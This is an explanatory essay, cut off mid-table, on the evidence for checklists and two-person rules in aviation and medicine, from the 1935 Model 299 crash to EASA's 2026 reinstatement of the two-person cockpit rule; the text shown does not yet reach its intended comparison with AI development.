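# Checklists and two-person rules in aviation and medicine: what they achieved and whether they transfer to AI development

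## What these rules are meant to prevent and how their effect is measured

Airline pilots and hospital staff follow some simple safety rules. Before take-off, one pilot reads a short list aloud and the other confirms each item. Surgical teams in many countries pause before the first cut to go through the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. In some hospitals, a second nurse recalculates the dose before the first nurse gives the drug. Some airlines send a member of the cabin crew into the cockpit whenever one of the two pilots leaves it. Many adopted this rule after the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a co-pilot alone at the controls flew an airliner into a mountainside.

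Checklists and two-person rules are mitigations, or measures that make a given failure less likely or less harmful. They are cheap and easy to explain, and they have a reputation for saving lives, but the evidence for that varies a good deal from rule to rule. If they work, other fields, including AI development, could copy them. Judging a rule requires knowing which failure it targets and how to tell whether that failure has become rarer.

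### Four kinds of failure

Safety specialists call a specific way that things go wrong a failure mode. Four kinds matter for checklists and two-person rules: someone forgets a step, does the wrong thing, becomes unable to act, or intends harm.

The classic use of a checklist is to prevent forgetting. *Safety in Healthcare*, which compares the flight deck with the operating room, gives examples of crews forgetting to extend the flaps before take-off, switch on the engine anti-icing in freezing air, or lower the landing gear on the final approach. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, calls such failures lapses and says they happen in familiar tasks, which trained people do without concentrating. More training therefore does not eliminate them. A written list can help because it does not depend on anyone's memory. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* (Conroy, Faught and colleagues,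 2023), a guide to checklists for physicists who work with medical radiation, classes most errors in medicine as failures in tasks people do automatically.

Some wrong actions are what HSE calls slips, such as pressing the wrong button while meaning to press the right one. Others are what HSE calls mistakes, in which a person does exactly what they intended but is wrong about what the situation required. A checklist can catch some slips if its items force people to look at the result. Conroy and colleagues recommend, for instance, that the checker write down the actual value from a treatment plan next to the upper and lower limits. A checklist does much less against mistakes, because a doctor who has made the wrong diagnosis can complete every item correctly and still give the wrong treatment. A second person is more useful against mistakes, if that person knows the task. In an independent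 double check, the second person repeats the task without seeing the first person's answer, and the two then compare results.

*Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter in the International Civil Aviation Organization's manual for aviation doctors, defines incapacitation as any reduction in medical fitness that is likely to jeopardise flight safety. It distinguishes obvious cases from subtle ones, in which the pilot may look well and keep working, but badly. A checklist cannot help a pilot who has collapsed, so someone else has to take over. Under the chapter's "two communication" rule, crew members should suspect a subtle incapacitation when a colleague fails to respond properly to two spoken messages. A checklist that two pilots read and answer aloud helps with detection because it regularly supplies such messages.

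A checklist offers almost no protection against a person who means harm, since that person can tick every box. HSE notes that people who deliberately break workplace rules rarely do so out of malice; mostly they want to get the job done. Rules against malice therefore address a small share of all failures, though sometimes a very destructive one. The best-developed example of such rules comes from nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people at any operation with a weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise, and both must be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures". The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) adds that they must act at once to stop such a procedure. It counts any opportunity for a lone person to tamper as a violation,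 even if no tampering occurred.

One rule can cover both honest error and sabotage in this case because the observer only needs to recognise that the act is wrong, whatever the motive. It is easy to copy the rule without meeting that condition. A flight attendant in the cockpit can see that the remaining pilot has collapsed and open the door, but it would normally take another pilot to notice a wrong entry in the flight computer.

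### Absolute and relative reductions

Suppose a hospital performs 10,000 operations a year and a forgotten step harms 20 of the patients. The hospital adopts a checklist, and the following year the number falls to 10. The relative reduction is 50 per cent. The absolute reduction is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1 percentage points, so the staff went through the checklist 1,000 times for every patient they spared. Both figures describe the same result, but the relative one sounds far more impressive. It is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. If the forgotten step had harmed one patient in five, the same halving would have spared 1,000 people.

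The number of harmed patients is an outcome measure. Researchers often report a process measure instead, such as the share of operations in which the team did all the steps. Process measures are much easier to collect because every operation yields an observation, whereas harm may occur only once in hundreds of operations. But staff can get better at doing the steps without reducing the number of patients harmed.

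### How studies separate a rule from everything else

The invented hospital carried out a before-and-after study. It compared harm at one hospital before and after introducing a measure, and found half as much afterwards. Portela, Pronovost and colleagues (2015), in *How to study improvement interventions*, write that the main weakness of this design without a comparison group is that it cannot account for a secular trend, a change that was already under way and would have continued without the measure.

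Such trends can be large. According to the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), there was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012 to 2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021 to 2025, a fall of about 37 per cent in the accident rate. In a simple before-and-after comparison, any rule that airlines introduced between the two periods, even a useless one, would seem to have prevented more than a third of fatal accidents.

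A return to the average can mislead in the same way. When a quantity varies partly by chance, an extreme value is usually followed by a more ordinary one. Very tall parents, for example, tend to have children shorter than themselves. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that this can easily be mistaken for the effect of a programme when there is no equivalent comparison group. Evaluations of safety rules are especially prone to this mistake, because organisations often adopt the rules just after something has gone wrong. If the hospital's usual figure was 12 harmed patients and the rise to 20 was bad luck, most of the improvement would have come anyway.

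The remedy is a comparison group that did not get the rule, preferably one chosen at random. Randomising individual patients rarely works with a checklist, because a surgical team that has learned it for one patient will not unlearn it for the next. A cluster randomised trial therefore assigns whole hospitals or wards at random. Patients in one hospital share the same staff and habits, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand spread over many hospitals. The trial therefore needs more patients in total than one that randomises individuals. Portela and colleagues advise using many small clusters rather than a few large ones, though adding clusters can be very expensive.

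In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital eventually adopts the rule, but the order is random. For example, twelve hospitals might begin without the checklist, with two more adopting it every two months until all twelve use it. Researchers can then compare hospitals that have started with hospitals still waiting, and each hospital with its own past. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, explain that the design suits measures that can't be introduced everywhere at once, and measures that people already expect to do more good than harm, so that withholding them would seem unethical. Because most of the checklist use falls in the later months, a secular trend gets mixed up with the effect unless the analysis adjusts for time. In the example in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, this adjustment turned a small apparent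 benefit into an uncertain estimate in the opposite direction.

Trends can also hide a real effect. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call this the "rising tide". Public concern about hospital infections, for example, prompts a trial of a new measure, but it also prompts hospitals everywhere to act. The comparison hospitals improve too, so the gap between the groups shrinks and the trial detects no effect. Contamination can have a similar result, when comparison hospitals hear about the measure under trial and copy it. Chen and colleagues suggest looking at hospitals outside the trial, since a rising tide would improve those as well. A null result from a controlled trial therefore means only that the rule added nothing detectable to what the comparison hospitals were doing at the time.

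### A formula for the expected benefit

A rough calculation helps to compare rules with one another, and to see where a promising one might fail:

expected benefit = frequency of the failure × share the rule could stop × compliance − harm the rule adds

Compliance here means how often people carry out the rule as intended, which may be much less often than they record it as done. All the harms have to be in the same unit.

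In a hypothetical group of clinics, errors harm 40 patients per 100,000 procedures. In 24 of these cases, somebody forgot a step; the other 16 were errors of judgement that a checklist would not prevent. The checklist could therefore prevent up to 60 per cent of the cases. If staff use it properly three times out of four, it prevents 40 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 18 cases. If it also causes 3, the net benefit is 15 patients per 100,000 procedures. A checklist could cause harm by interrupting someone at a bad moment, or by creating what Conroy and colleagues describe as an illusion that everything is fine because the list is complete. They also warn of "checklist fatigue" where there are too many lists.

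If staff use the checklist properly only one time in four, it prevents 6 cases and still causes 3, assuming the added harm stays the same. At one time in eight, it prevents only 3, so the net benefit is zero. Multiplying the terms also assumes that staff skip the checklist at random. If they skip it mostly on hectic days, when they are most likely to forget something, the true benefit is smaller than the calculated one.

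### Failures too rare to count

A large trial can check the calculation for a failure that harms one patient in a few hundred, but not for some of the much rarer failures that worry airlines. If a type of accident happened once in 20 million flights, the world would see about two a year, based on the 38.7 million flights IATA counted in 2025. A rule that halved the risk would reduce the number from about 20 in a decade to about 10. But even if the rule did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap that large between two decades more than one time in ten. Two decades of data from every airline in the world would therefore not be enough to show whether the rule worked, and aircraft, training and much else would have changed in that time as well.

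A clean record is even weaker evidence. An airline that adopts the rule and then completes a million flights without the accident had a 95 per cent chance of doing so without it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends using the "rule of three" for medical studies that report no harm. Under this rule, after n trials without an event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. For the airline, that is 3 in a million, or 60 times the original rate of one in 20 million. Showing that the risk was below one in 20 million would take 60 million flights without the accident, which is more than a year and a half of world traffic.

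Rarity also makes it hard to measure the last term of the formula, the harm the rule itself causes. If the rule could stop half of these accidents and crews complied nine times out of ten, it would prevent one accident in about 44 million flights. If it also caused one in 40 million, it would do more harm than good, but those accidents would be too rare to count as well. Regulators have had to judge two-person rules despite this difficulty. *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists four significant occurrences with a pilot alone in the cockpit over about fifteen years and calls the overall likelihood of incapacitation or intentional acts "very low". Based on operating experience, safety data and feedback from airlines and authorities, it judges that two-person policies have not added risks greater than the one they address.

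Analysts can break a rare accident into more common parts and estimate each of them. Aviation doctors have long worked this way. The Flight Safety Foundation cites research that puts medical incapacitation of a pilot at about 0.45 cases per million flight hours, which is frequent enough to count across an industry. *Flight Crew Incapacitation* estimates how much a second pilot helps. It assumes that only a tenth of a typical flight is critical, roughly the first and last three minutes of an hour, and that the second pilot would fail to save the aircraft in one of every hundred incapacitations during those minutes. Multiplying 1/10 by 1/100 gives 1/1,000, so the second pilot cuts the risk of a fatal accident from incapacitation a thousandfold. To keep such accidents to one in a billion flying hours, a regulator can therefore accept a pilot whose own risk of incapacitation is one in a million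 hours, or about 1 per cent a year.

This "1% rule" assumes that the other pilot is present and, above all, that incapacitations happen at random moments and the other pilot nearly always copes. According to the chapter, the rule cannot apply to a solo pilot in public transport. A two-pilot aircraft also has only one pilot at the controls while the other is out of the cockpit.

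## Checklists in the cockpit

Most histories of the pilot's checklist begin with a crash at Wright Field, Ohio, on 30 October 1935. The US Army Air Corps was choosing a new bomber, and Boeing's four-engined Model 299 was the clear favourite. It took off, climbed far too steeply, stalled at about 300 feet, fell onto the airfield and burst into flames. The Army's pilot, Major Ployer Hill, and Boeing's test pilot, Leslie Tower, died of their injuries. The aircraft had a built-in lock to stop the wind from moving the rudder and the elevator, the hinged part of the tail that raises or lowers the nose. The lock was still engaged at takeoff.

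### The popular story and the record

Davoren's *How the Pilot's Checklist Came About* gives the usual version of the story. Hill had so much to attend to in the new aircraft that he forgot the lock, investigators blamed "pilot error", and a group of test pilots then devised the checklist. Pilots using it flew the Model 299 for 18 million miles without an accident. The surgeon Atul Gawande told much the same story in a 2007 *New Yorker* article about checklists in medicine, though Health Beat's *Atul Gawande's Manifesto* quotes his figure as 1.8 million miles.

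The investigators were less definite. According to their findings, given in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash*, the lock had held the elevator slightly raised. This made little difference at low speed, but the force on the elevator grew with the square of the airspeed and pushed the nose up until the aircraft stalled. When Hill pushed the control column forward, only some small tabs on the elevator moved, and they raised the nose further. The investigators thought it improbable that any pilot would have discovered the problem in time. They left three explanations open: nobody tried to release the lock, Hill pressed the handle only part of the way, or he pressed it fully and the mechanism did not let go. They had no evidence that the lock had ever malfunctioned.

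The best evidence that the crew forgot the lock comes from the co-pilot, Lieutenant Donald Putt, who survived. Samuel, in *30 Oct 1935*, relays Putt's recollection that neither he nor Hill had unlocked the controls. Schultz (2012), in *Where did checklists come from?*, quotes a 1974 interview in which Putt said the crew had been in a hurry. Putt also remembered moving the controls before take-off, but this may not have revealed the lock, because on this aircraft the column could still move the tabs while the elevator stayed fixed. A checklist item that only told the pilots to move the controls might therefore have failed, so the item would have had to name the lock.

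Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) describes several forerunners of the cockpit checklist, including a British squadron commander's 1918 notes on flying the Bristol Fighter and a 1919 list of 33 rules for American airfields. It credits the crash with turning a scattered practice into a standard one. It also says that the investigators implied pilot error but never stated it directly.

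The 13 test aircraft the Army bought after the crash flew more than 9,200 hours over several years without a major accident, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Fortress Went Down* (2004). At 200 miles an hour, that is about 1.8 million miles, which may be the source of Gawande's figure. Davoren's figure of 18 million would have required an average speed of almost 2,000 miles an hour. The aircraft did have at least one minor accident. This Day in Aviation's *2 December 1936* records that one nosed over on landing in Seattle that month and needed repairs.

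Even without a major accident, 9,200 hours is a short record. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as one major accident in about 3,000 hours. The pilots also knew why the first aircraft had crashed and might well have remembered the lock without a checklist.

### How crews go through a list

An airliner carries a set of short checklists, one for each stage of the flight: before the engines start, while taxiing, before take-off, in the climb, in the descent, before landing and after parking. Pilots often use an event as the cue to begin a list. They start the before-start list when the doors close, and the before-take-off list when they reach the stop line by the runway. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA, describes two main methods of going through a list.

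Pilots usually use checklists by the do-verify method, also called challenge and response. They first set up the aircraft from memory, moving their hands and eyes across the panels in a fixed order. Then they use the list to verify the most important settings. One pilot reads out "flaps", both look at the flap handle and the gauge, and the other states the setting, such as "fifteen". A wrong setting remains only if somebody made an error during the set-up and both pilots then missed it.

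With the read-do method, one pilot reads an item and the other sets the control and announces its new position. The crew works from the list instead of setting up from memory first, so the list doesn't serve as a second check. If an interrupted crew resumes one line too far down, the missed step is easy to overlook. Most airlines prefer do-verify, though many use read-do for particular stages such as starting the engines.

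All these are normal checklists, used on flights where nothing has gone wrong. Emergency checklists, usually in a separate handbook, guide the crew through a malfunction. Normal checklists can become a chore by the fifth flight of the day, but pilots tend to take emergency checklists seriously because they rarely need them and know that a slip could turn a routine fault into an accident.

Both kinds played a part in an incident on a Republic Airlines flight in 1983. Just after take-off, a knob came off the autopilot and distracted the pilots. The captain called for the climb checklist earlier than usual. The first officer was running it alone and had to stop to retract the flaps and change radio frequency. He apparently never switched on the pumps for the centre fuel tank. At 35,000 feet, both engines stopped, although that tank still held plenty of fuel. The crew ran the emergency checklist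 and switched on all the pumps, and the engines restarted at 12,200 feet.

### What Degani and Wiener saw

Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews at one US airline on 72 flights from a spare seat in the cockpit. The crews did not know exactly what the observer was looking for. The researchers also interviewed pilots from seven airlines and studied reports of accidents and incidents.

Some of the observed pilots touched the card without taking it out of its slot, then recited the list from memory. Others read the items from the card but did not look up to check their colleague's answers. Many answered immediately, without looking at the control. A few called out several items together and got several answers back. Two of the six Boeing 757 crews each skipped the checklists for most of a short flight at the end of the day. In both cases, the first officer was flying and did not object.

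Even a pilot who looks at the control can miss a wrong setting. Several pilots told Degani and Wiener that they had looked straight at a wrong setting and seen the right one. After hundreds of flights with the flap handle at 5 degrees, a pilot can look at a handle at zero and call "flaps five".

Long checklists made the problem worse. One airline's list for the DC-9, a short-route aircraft, had 81 items between engine start and take-off. For roughly the same stage, one airline's Boeing 757 list had 50 items and another's had 13. Managers sometimes added an item after a single pilot's mistake, or to show an inspector that they had dealt with a problem. Degani and Wiener call this using the checklist as a "dumping site", and warn that pilots take a list less seriously when it fills up with minor items.

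Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots answer with the actual setting, because "checked" and "set" are too easy to say without looking. They want the most critical items near the top, since interruptions become more likely as time passes, and a second check of the flaps shortly before take-off. They also recommend ending the list with a spoken announcement that it is complete. A paper card does not show which items the crew has completed, and they cite an estimate from nuclear power plants that people miss 1% of items on a list without tick boxes and 0.3% on a list with them. In a flight simulator, crews with a computerised checklist took longer but made fewer errors than crews with a paper one.

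### Take-offs without flaps

Flaps and slats are panels that extend from the back and front of an airliner's wings to provide extra lift at low speed. If they are not extended for take-off, the aircraft may leave the runway but be unable to climb. The aircraft still taxis normally, and the pilots usually cannot see the wings well enough to notice the mistake. The two remaining safeguards are the checklist and an automatic warning that should sound if the pilots apply take-off power with the flaps in the wrong position.

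In 1968, a Pan American Boeing 707 crashed in Alaska after a take-off without flaps. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, called for a review of airline checklists so that they would remind crews of every critical item immediately before take-off, but crews continued to forget the flaps.

In August 1987, Northwest Airlines flight 255, an MD-82, crashed just after take-off from Detroit. The crew had not extended the flaps, an error they should have caught with the taxi checklist. Northwest's pilots normally completed this checklist within a minute or two of moving off, but this crew had to deal with new weather information and a change of runway. By the time they had finished, the aircraft had passed the point where they would usually have begun the list. The captain never called for it, and the first officer did not prompt him, although the airline's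 rules required him to. The NTSB speculated that the first officer had put off extending the flaps until he knew which runway they would use. The automatic warning also failed, for reasons the investigators did not establish.

A year later, Delta Air Lines flight 1141, a Boeing 727, crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth. Its crew did read the taxi checklist. The cockpit voice recorder captured the flight engineer calling "flaps" and the first officer giving the correct reply, "fifteen, fifteen, green light", less than a second later. That left almost no time to look at the handle, the gauge and the light, let alone move the handle. The flaps came near the end of the list, after engine start. The crew, thinking they were fourth in line for take-off, had delayed the start. Within 15 seconds of beginning it, they received clearance onto the runway, and they hurried through the remaining items. The automatic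 warning failed again, this time because of a faulty component.

The two crews made different mistakes, so they needed different remedies. An alarm that reminds pilots to start the list might have helped the Northwest crew. It would not have helped the Delta crew, who had already said all the right words, much as hospital staff sometimes tick boxes for checks that nobody has made. Degani and Wiener recommend putting the flaps higher up the list, which might have helped the Delta crew because they would have reached that item while they still believed they had plenty of time.

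Many airlines revised their checklists in response to Degani and Wiener's work, but such accidents continued. On 20 August 2008, Spanair flight 5022, also an MD-82, crashed while taking off from Madrid with its flaps not set. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) groups it with the two American accidents as a case of a forgotten step. The crew's checks failed to catch the error, and the warning that should have alerted them did not sound.

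Automatic warnings are better than these accidents make them look, because when a warning works, the pilot abandons the take-off and there is no accident. Pilots have reported many such take-offs. One pilot wrote to NASA's confidential reporting system about rolling onto the runway in a hurry after missing the taxi checklist. As soon as the pilot advanced the power levers, a recorded voice said "flaps/slats".

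Some invented numbers illustrate how the checklist and the warning combine. If crews forget the flaps once in 10,000 take-offs, the checklist misses one in 20 of those cases, and the warning fails one time in 1,000, there will be one accident in 200 million take-offs, or about one every five years at today's traffic. Without the checklist, there would be nearly four a year. Even a checklist that misses some errors is therefore worth having, provided that it and the warning fail independently. They may not, because pilots who trust the warning may check less carefully. Some airlines follow Boeing's policy for the 757 and deliberately leave out items that the aircraft's computer already monitors. This keeps the list short but removes a second safeguard for those items.

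Pilots can also misunderstand a warning. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) describes a Helios Airways Boeing 737 that left Cyprus in 2005 with its cabin pressure control set to manual. The pilots missed the setting during their preparations, on the before-start checklist and again on the after-take-off checklist. When the cabin altitude warning sounded, they apparently mistook it for the warning about flaps and other take-off settings. They kept climbing until they passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died.

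### Sixty flights and 899 deviations

Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crews on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines to find out how often checks go wrong. He noted every time a crew didn't follow the airline's written procedures exactly. He and Dismukes call these cases "deviations" rather than "errors" because some may have been sensible in the circumstances.

| Kind of deviation | Number | Average per flight | Share caught |
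|---|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 3.2 | 14% |
| Monitoring the aircraft and the other pilot | 391 | 6.5 | 6% |
| Other procedures, such as setting up systems | 314 | 5.2 | 35% |
| All | 899 | 15.0 | 18% |

In nearly half of the checklist deviations, either the crew treated a do-verify list as a read-do list, setting the controls only as they read the items, or a pilot answered without looking. Degani and Wiener had described both habits twenty years earlier. Crews also skipped items, recited lists from memory, started them at a bad moment or never started them. The most common lapse in monitoring was a late or missing callout, usually the call to the other pilot that 1,000 feet remain before levelling off.

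Dismukes and Berman count a deviation as caught if a pilot corrected it or at least mentioned it. The 14 per cent is therefore the share of lapses in using checklists that pilots caught, not the share of errors that checklists catch. The closest figure to the latter is the 35 per cent for other procedures, which includes errors that pilots noticed by any means. How often pilots caught a deviation also depended heavily on how visible its consequences were. They caught 32 of the 62 cases in which someone had set up a system wrongly, but only one of the 48 in which they had used a do-verify list as a read-do list. Captains who were monitoring caught 28 per cent of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers in that role caught only 12 per cent.

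Fifteen deviations per flight is probably well below 1 per cent of the opportunities for them, by Dismukes and Berman's estimate. One of the airlines had 197 items on its normal checklists, and a pilot could deviate on each in several ways. Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences on 31 of the flights and found that 89 per cent of the deviations had no discernible effect, while 9 per cent put the aircraft into an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or configuration. About half of the flights had no more than two deviations in checklist use, and the others had between three and 13.

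Other studies have found higher catch rates. Dismukes and Berman cite 36 per cent in earlier observations of airline flights and 63 per cent in a simulator. They think their own figure is lower partly because Berman recorded trivial deviations that other observers would have ignored. With only one observer on each flight, nobody could check his judgement, and he had to infer where the pilots were looking from the direction of their heads. The crews also knew he was watching, so they may have been more careful than usual.

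### Evidence without a comparison group

None of this research measures how many accidents checklists prevent. US regulations require every airline to have them, so researchers have no similar airlines without checklists to compare against. Checklists also became standard over the same decades as more reliable engines, automatic warnings, flight simulators and better crew training, so the fall in accident rates doesn't show how much each change contributed. The simulator experiments that Degani and Wiener cite compare one type of checklist with another, not a checklist with none.

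Accident reports are more useful for establishing how a safeguard failed than for counting how often such failures happen. The Delta recording alone proves that a crew can give every correct answer and still take off without flaps. Degani and Wiener decided against a statistical analysis of the accident reports they had collected, because most of them described the outcome but not the kind of checklist error that had contributed to it.

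Of 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to the crew, Dismukes and Berman found five in which the pilots forgot a critical task and the checklist did not catch it. Perfect use of the checklist might have prevented up to about a fifth of those accidents. This count leaves out the accidents that checklists already prevent, because a flight on which the checklist catches the error usually lands normally and no accident report is written.

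Pilots sometimes report such cases. In one report to NASA's reporting system, a crew had selected 5 degrees of flap for a take-off that required 15. They missed the error at first but corrected it before finishing the taxi checklist. Reports like this are direct evidence that checklists catch the kind of error behind the flap accidents. But because pilots choose what to report, we can't tell from these reports how often checklists catch such errors.

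## The rule that no pilot is left alone in the cockpit

Reading a checklist aloud takes two pilots, but on many flights one pilot leaves the cockpit for a few minutes to use the lavatory. Under the two-person cockpit rule, a flight attendant usually comes in and sits on a spare seat behind the pilots' seats until that pilot returns.

### The locked door

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required airliners to have secure cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. According to EASA's July 2015 report, *Task Force on Measures Following the Accident of Germanwings Flight 9525*, the rules focused on threats from outside the cockpit and did not fully account for a threat from inside.

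On an Airbus A321, the cockpit door normally stays locked for the whole flight. To enter, a crew member types a code on a keypad, which sounds a chime in the cockpit, and a pilot releases the lock with a switch. If nobody responds, the crew member can type an emergency code. This triggers a more noticeable sound, and after a set delay the door unlocks by itself, in case the pilots have passed out. Because a hijacker might learn the emergency code, the pilots can cancel the unlocking by moving the switch to "LOCK". This works well as long as the threat is in the cabin, but a pilot alone in the cockpit can use the same switch to keep the other one out.

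The two-person rule began after the 2001 attacks as a defence against hijackers, although people now associate it with dangerous or incapacitated pilots. Airlines sent a second person into the cockpit to check the area outside the door so that a pilot didn't have to leave the controls. Cameras later took over this task, but a number of airlines in Europe and North America kept the practice.

On 24 March 2015, Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320, left Barcelona for Düsseldorf. Shortly after it reached cruising altitude, the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, alone in the cockpit, put the aircraft into a steady descent. He did not open the door when the captain asked to come in. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 144 passengers and six crew members. Doctors had treated Lubitz for mental health problems in the months before. The French investigators concluded that he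 had planned and deliberately caused the crash.

One possible response was to make the cockpit door impossible to lock from inside. EASA's task force decided against changing the locks because crews sometimes need them. In 2012, for example, the crew of a US flight used the manual lock, a backup for the electronic one, to keep out a pilot who had suddenly become mentally ill. EASA estimated from ten airlines' data that crews use the manual lock once in 250,000 flights. The task force thought that a second person in the cockpit could reduce the risk of a pilot misusing the lock.

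### From a general recommendation to each airline's choice

EASA had already recommended the two-person rule on 27 March 2015, three days after the crash. It advised airlines to keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times, one of them a qualified pilot, or to take other equally effective measures. The recommendation was temporary, and many airlines adopted it.

In July, the task force advised keeping the rule because of its possible safety benefits, the public's confidence in it and its use by so many airlines already. Neither EASA nor its American counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), knew of any incident caused by a flight attendant's presence in the cockpit. The task force had no measurement of the benefit, however, and asked for an evaluation after a year. It also thought that better medical and psychological assessment of pilots offered more room for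 improvement than any measure involving the cockpit door.

The evaluation was an online survey, which EASA reported in *Summary of survey results on Assessment of effectiveness of 2-persons-in-the-cockpit recommendation* (2016). It drew 3,784 responses from 56 countries, including 1,461 from Germany. Individual pilots supplied 86 per cent of the responses, and their views matched those of their unions. To stop pilots from dominating the result, EASA also analysed a smaller sample of 268 responses. This included all 87 airlines and other commercial operators, all 22 national authorities and all 65 trade associations that had responded, but only 50 individual pilots, 35 cabin crew and nine others.

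In the smaller sample, 81 respondents (30 per cent) considered the rule effective and appropriate, 165 (62 per cent) did not, and 22 had no opinion. Among all those who saw new risks in the rule, the most common worry was security, followed by safety, extra work and stress for the cabin crew, and distraction of the pilot. Respondents suggested alternatives such as better psychological examinations and a toilet inside the secure area.

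The survey measured the opinions of volunteers, and EASA warned that the results might not be representative of the industry. Every week, pilots and airlines see the practical problems of having an attendant in the cockpit, but they have hardly any experience of the events the rule is meant to prevent. The two-to-one majority is therefore better evidence about the rule's drawbacks than about its benefits.

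In July 2016, EASA replaced its recommendation and left each airline to assess the risks and decide whether to keep the rule. *CASA Tells Airlines to Decide Future of "Two in the Cockpit" Practice*, a Flight Safety Foundation article, lists some of the factors EASA told airlines to consider, including how they screened their crews psychologically, how stable their jobs were, and whether pilots had access to psychological support.

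German airlines dropped the rule in April 2017. Their association, the BDL, argued that letting more people into the cockpit and opening the door more often would make it easier for attackers to force their way in. DW's *Germany does away with 'two-person' cockpit rule* (2017) reports that the BDL cited a historical survey that counted 1,074 hijackings since 1931 but only four pilot suicides. The association also pointed out that an attendant in the cockpit cannot help passengers in an emergency.

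The hijacking figure is a poor measure of the rule's risk. Seventy of the years it covers came before reinforced cockpit doors. More importantly, it counts all past hijackings, while the rule's risk is the number of additional hijackings that result from an attendant entering the cockpit. The door has to open when a pilot leaves and again when the pilot returns, with or without the rule. If the attendant and the pilot change places each time, the door need not open more often, though it may stay open longer.

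Australia followed in 2018, when its Civil Aviation Safety Authority let each airline decide whether to keep the rule. After the Germanwings crash, the airlines had agreed with the government to apply it on aircraft with more than 50 passenger seats. They then assessed the risks in detail and told the authority that the rule did not reduce risk any further and had little deterrent effect. They also said that the second person might distract the pilot, touch a switch by accident or, knowing little about flying, overreact to something normal. They conceded that an attendant could help if the remaining pilot fell ill, but thought the new risks outweighed this. The Flight Safety Foundation's account does not quantify any of these risks.

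### Ten minutes without a pilot

On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa A321 was flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 205 people on board. Lufthansa had required two people in the cockpit for some years but had dropped the rule after deciding that it did not make flights safer. *Technical report IN-001/2024*, from Spain's Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission, reconstructs what happened from the flight recorders.

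| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:31:30 | The captain goes to the lavatory and the cockpit door closes |
| 10:32:06 | The co-pilot has a seizure |
| 10:32:15 to 10:32:49 | He accidentally switches off a flight-control computer, pushes hard on the right rudder pedal and changes radar and radio settings |
| 10:34:51 | An air traffic controller starts calling the aircraft and gets no answer to three calls |
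| 10:35:31 | Another Lufthansa flight contacts the next controller, and the first controller takes it for the missing one |
| 10:39:27 | The captain tries the normal door code, the first of up to five attempts |
| 10:40:47 | A flight attendant calls the cockpit on the intercom, without success |
| 10:41:52 | The captain types the emergency code |
| 10:42:04 | The co-pilot opens the door by hand before the delay has run out, and the captain takes over |

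The co-pilot's seizure began 36 seconds after the cockpit door closed behind the captain, and the aircraft then flew for almost exactly ten minutes with nobody supervising it. The two pilots had just been discussing the weather, and the captain had noticed nothing unusual. The co-pilot had passed his last medical examination nine months earlier, but no examination could have revealed his neurological condition before the first symptoms. The captain diverted to Madrid and landed safely about 20 minutes after taking over.

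The push on the pedal rolled the aircraft by 5 degrees before the autopilot corrected it. The autopilot may have come close to disconnecting, because the force reached 488 newtons and it takes between 450 and 500 to move the pedal far enough to disconnect it. In a European database of incidents, the investigators found three other flights on which a pilot suddenly became incapacitated and moved the controls involuntarily. The autopilot disconnected on two of them. On all three, the second pilot was in the cockpit and took control immediately.

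With the rule in place, an attendant would have seen the seizure begin. The captain could have been back within a minute or two instead of ten, and would not have had to depend on the door code. The code might have failed, because the co-pilot could have locked the door by accident. The door switch is on the central console between the pilots, as is the radar selector that he knocked. But an attendant could not have flown the aircraft if the autopilot had disconnected in the first few seconds.

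The Spanish investigators recommended that EASA tell airlines about the incident so they could reassess the risk. On 18 May 2026, EASA went further and reinstated the two-person rule as its preferred approach.

EASA's reasons had changed. In 2015 it was responding to a pilot who had locked the door and crashed on purpose. Its stated aim in 2026 is to prevent a loss of control if a lone pilot is incapacitated. For pilots' mental health, it points to medical certification and psychological support. The procedure is the same, but it now mainly targets incapacitation, which a flight attendant is much better equipped to deal with than a deliberate crash.

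EASA also responded to many of the earlier objections. The attendant must not sit in a pilot's seat, and needs training in emergency equipment, avoiding distraction and what to do if the pilot is obviously incapacitated. Airlines should choose someone with more than a year's experience, but not the senior attendant, who has to manage the cabin. They should also keep the door open as briefly as possible. The rule does not apply to aircraft without a spare cockpit seat or to flights with fewer than two cabin crew.

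The recommendation is still not binding. In 2016, airlines could choose the rule after weighing the risks. The rule is now the default, and an airline that wants to leave it out has to show in a documented risk assessment that its own measures are equally safe.

### Pilots who mean harm

*Suicide and Murder-Suicide Involving Aircraft* (Kenedi et al., 2016) reviews cases up to April 2015 from medical databases, accident records and news reports, excluding terrorism and military attacks. It identifies 13 murder-suicides in which the pilot was responsible, including one attempt that killed only the pilot. Six of the 13 involved pilots of passenger airliners.

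| Flight | Deaths | Status | The other pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Air Lines, 1982 | 24 | Established | In the cockpit |
| Royal Air Maroc, 1994 | 44 | Probable | Locked out |
| SilkAir 185, 1997 | 104 | Probable | Had left |
| EgyptAir 990, 1999 | 217 | Probable | Had left |
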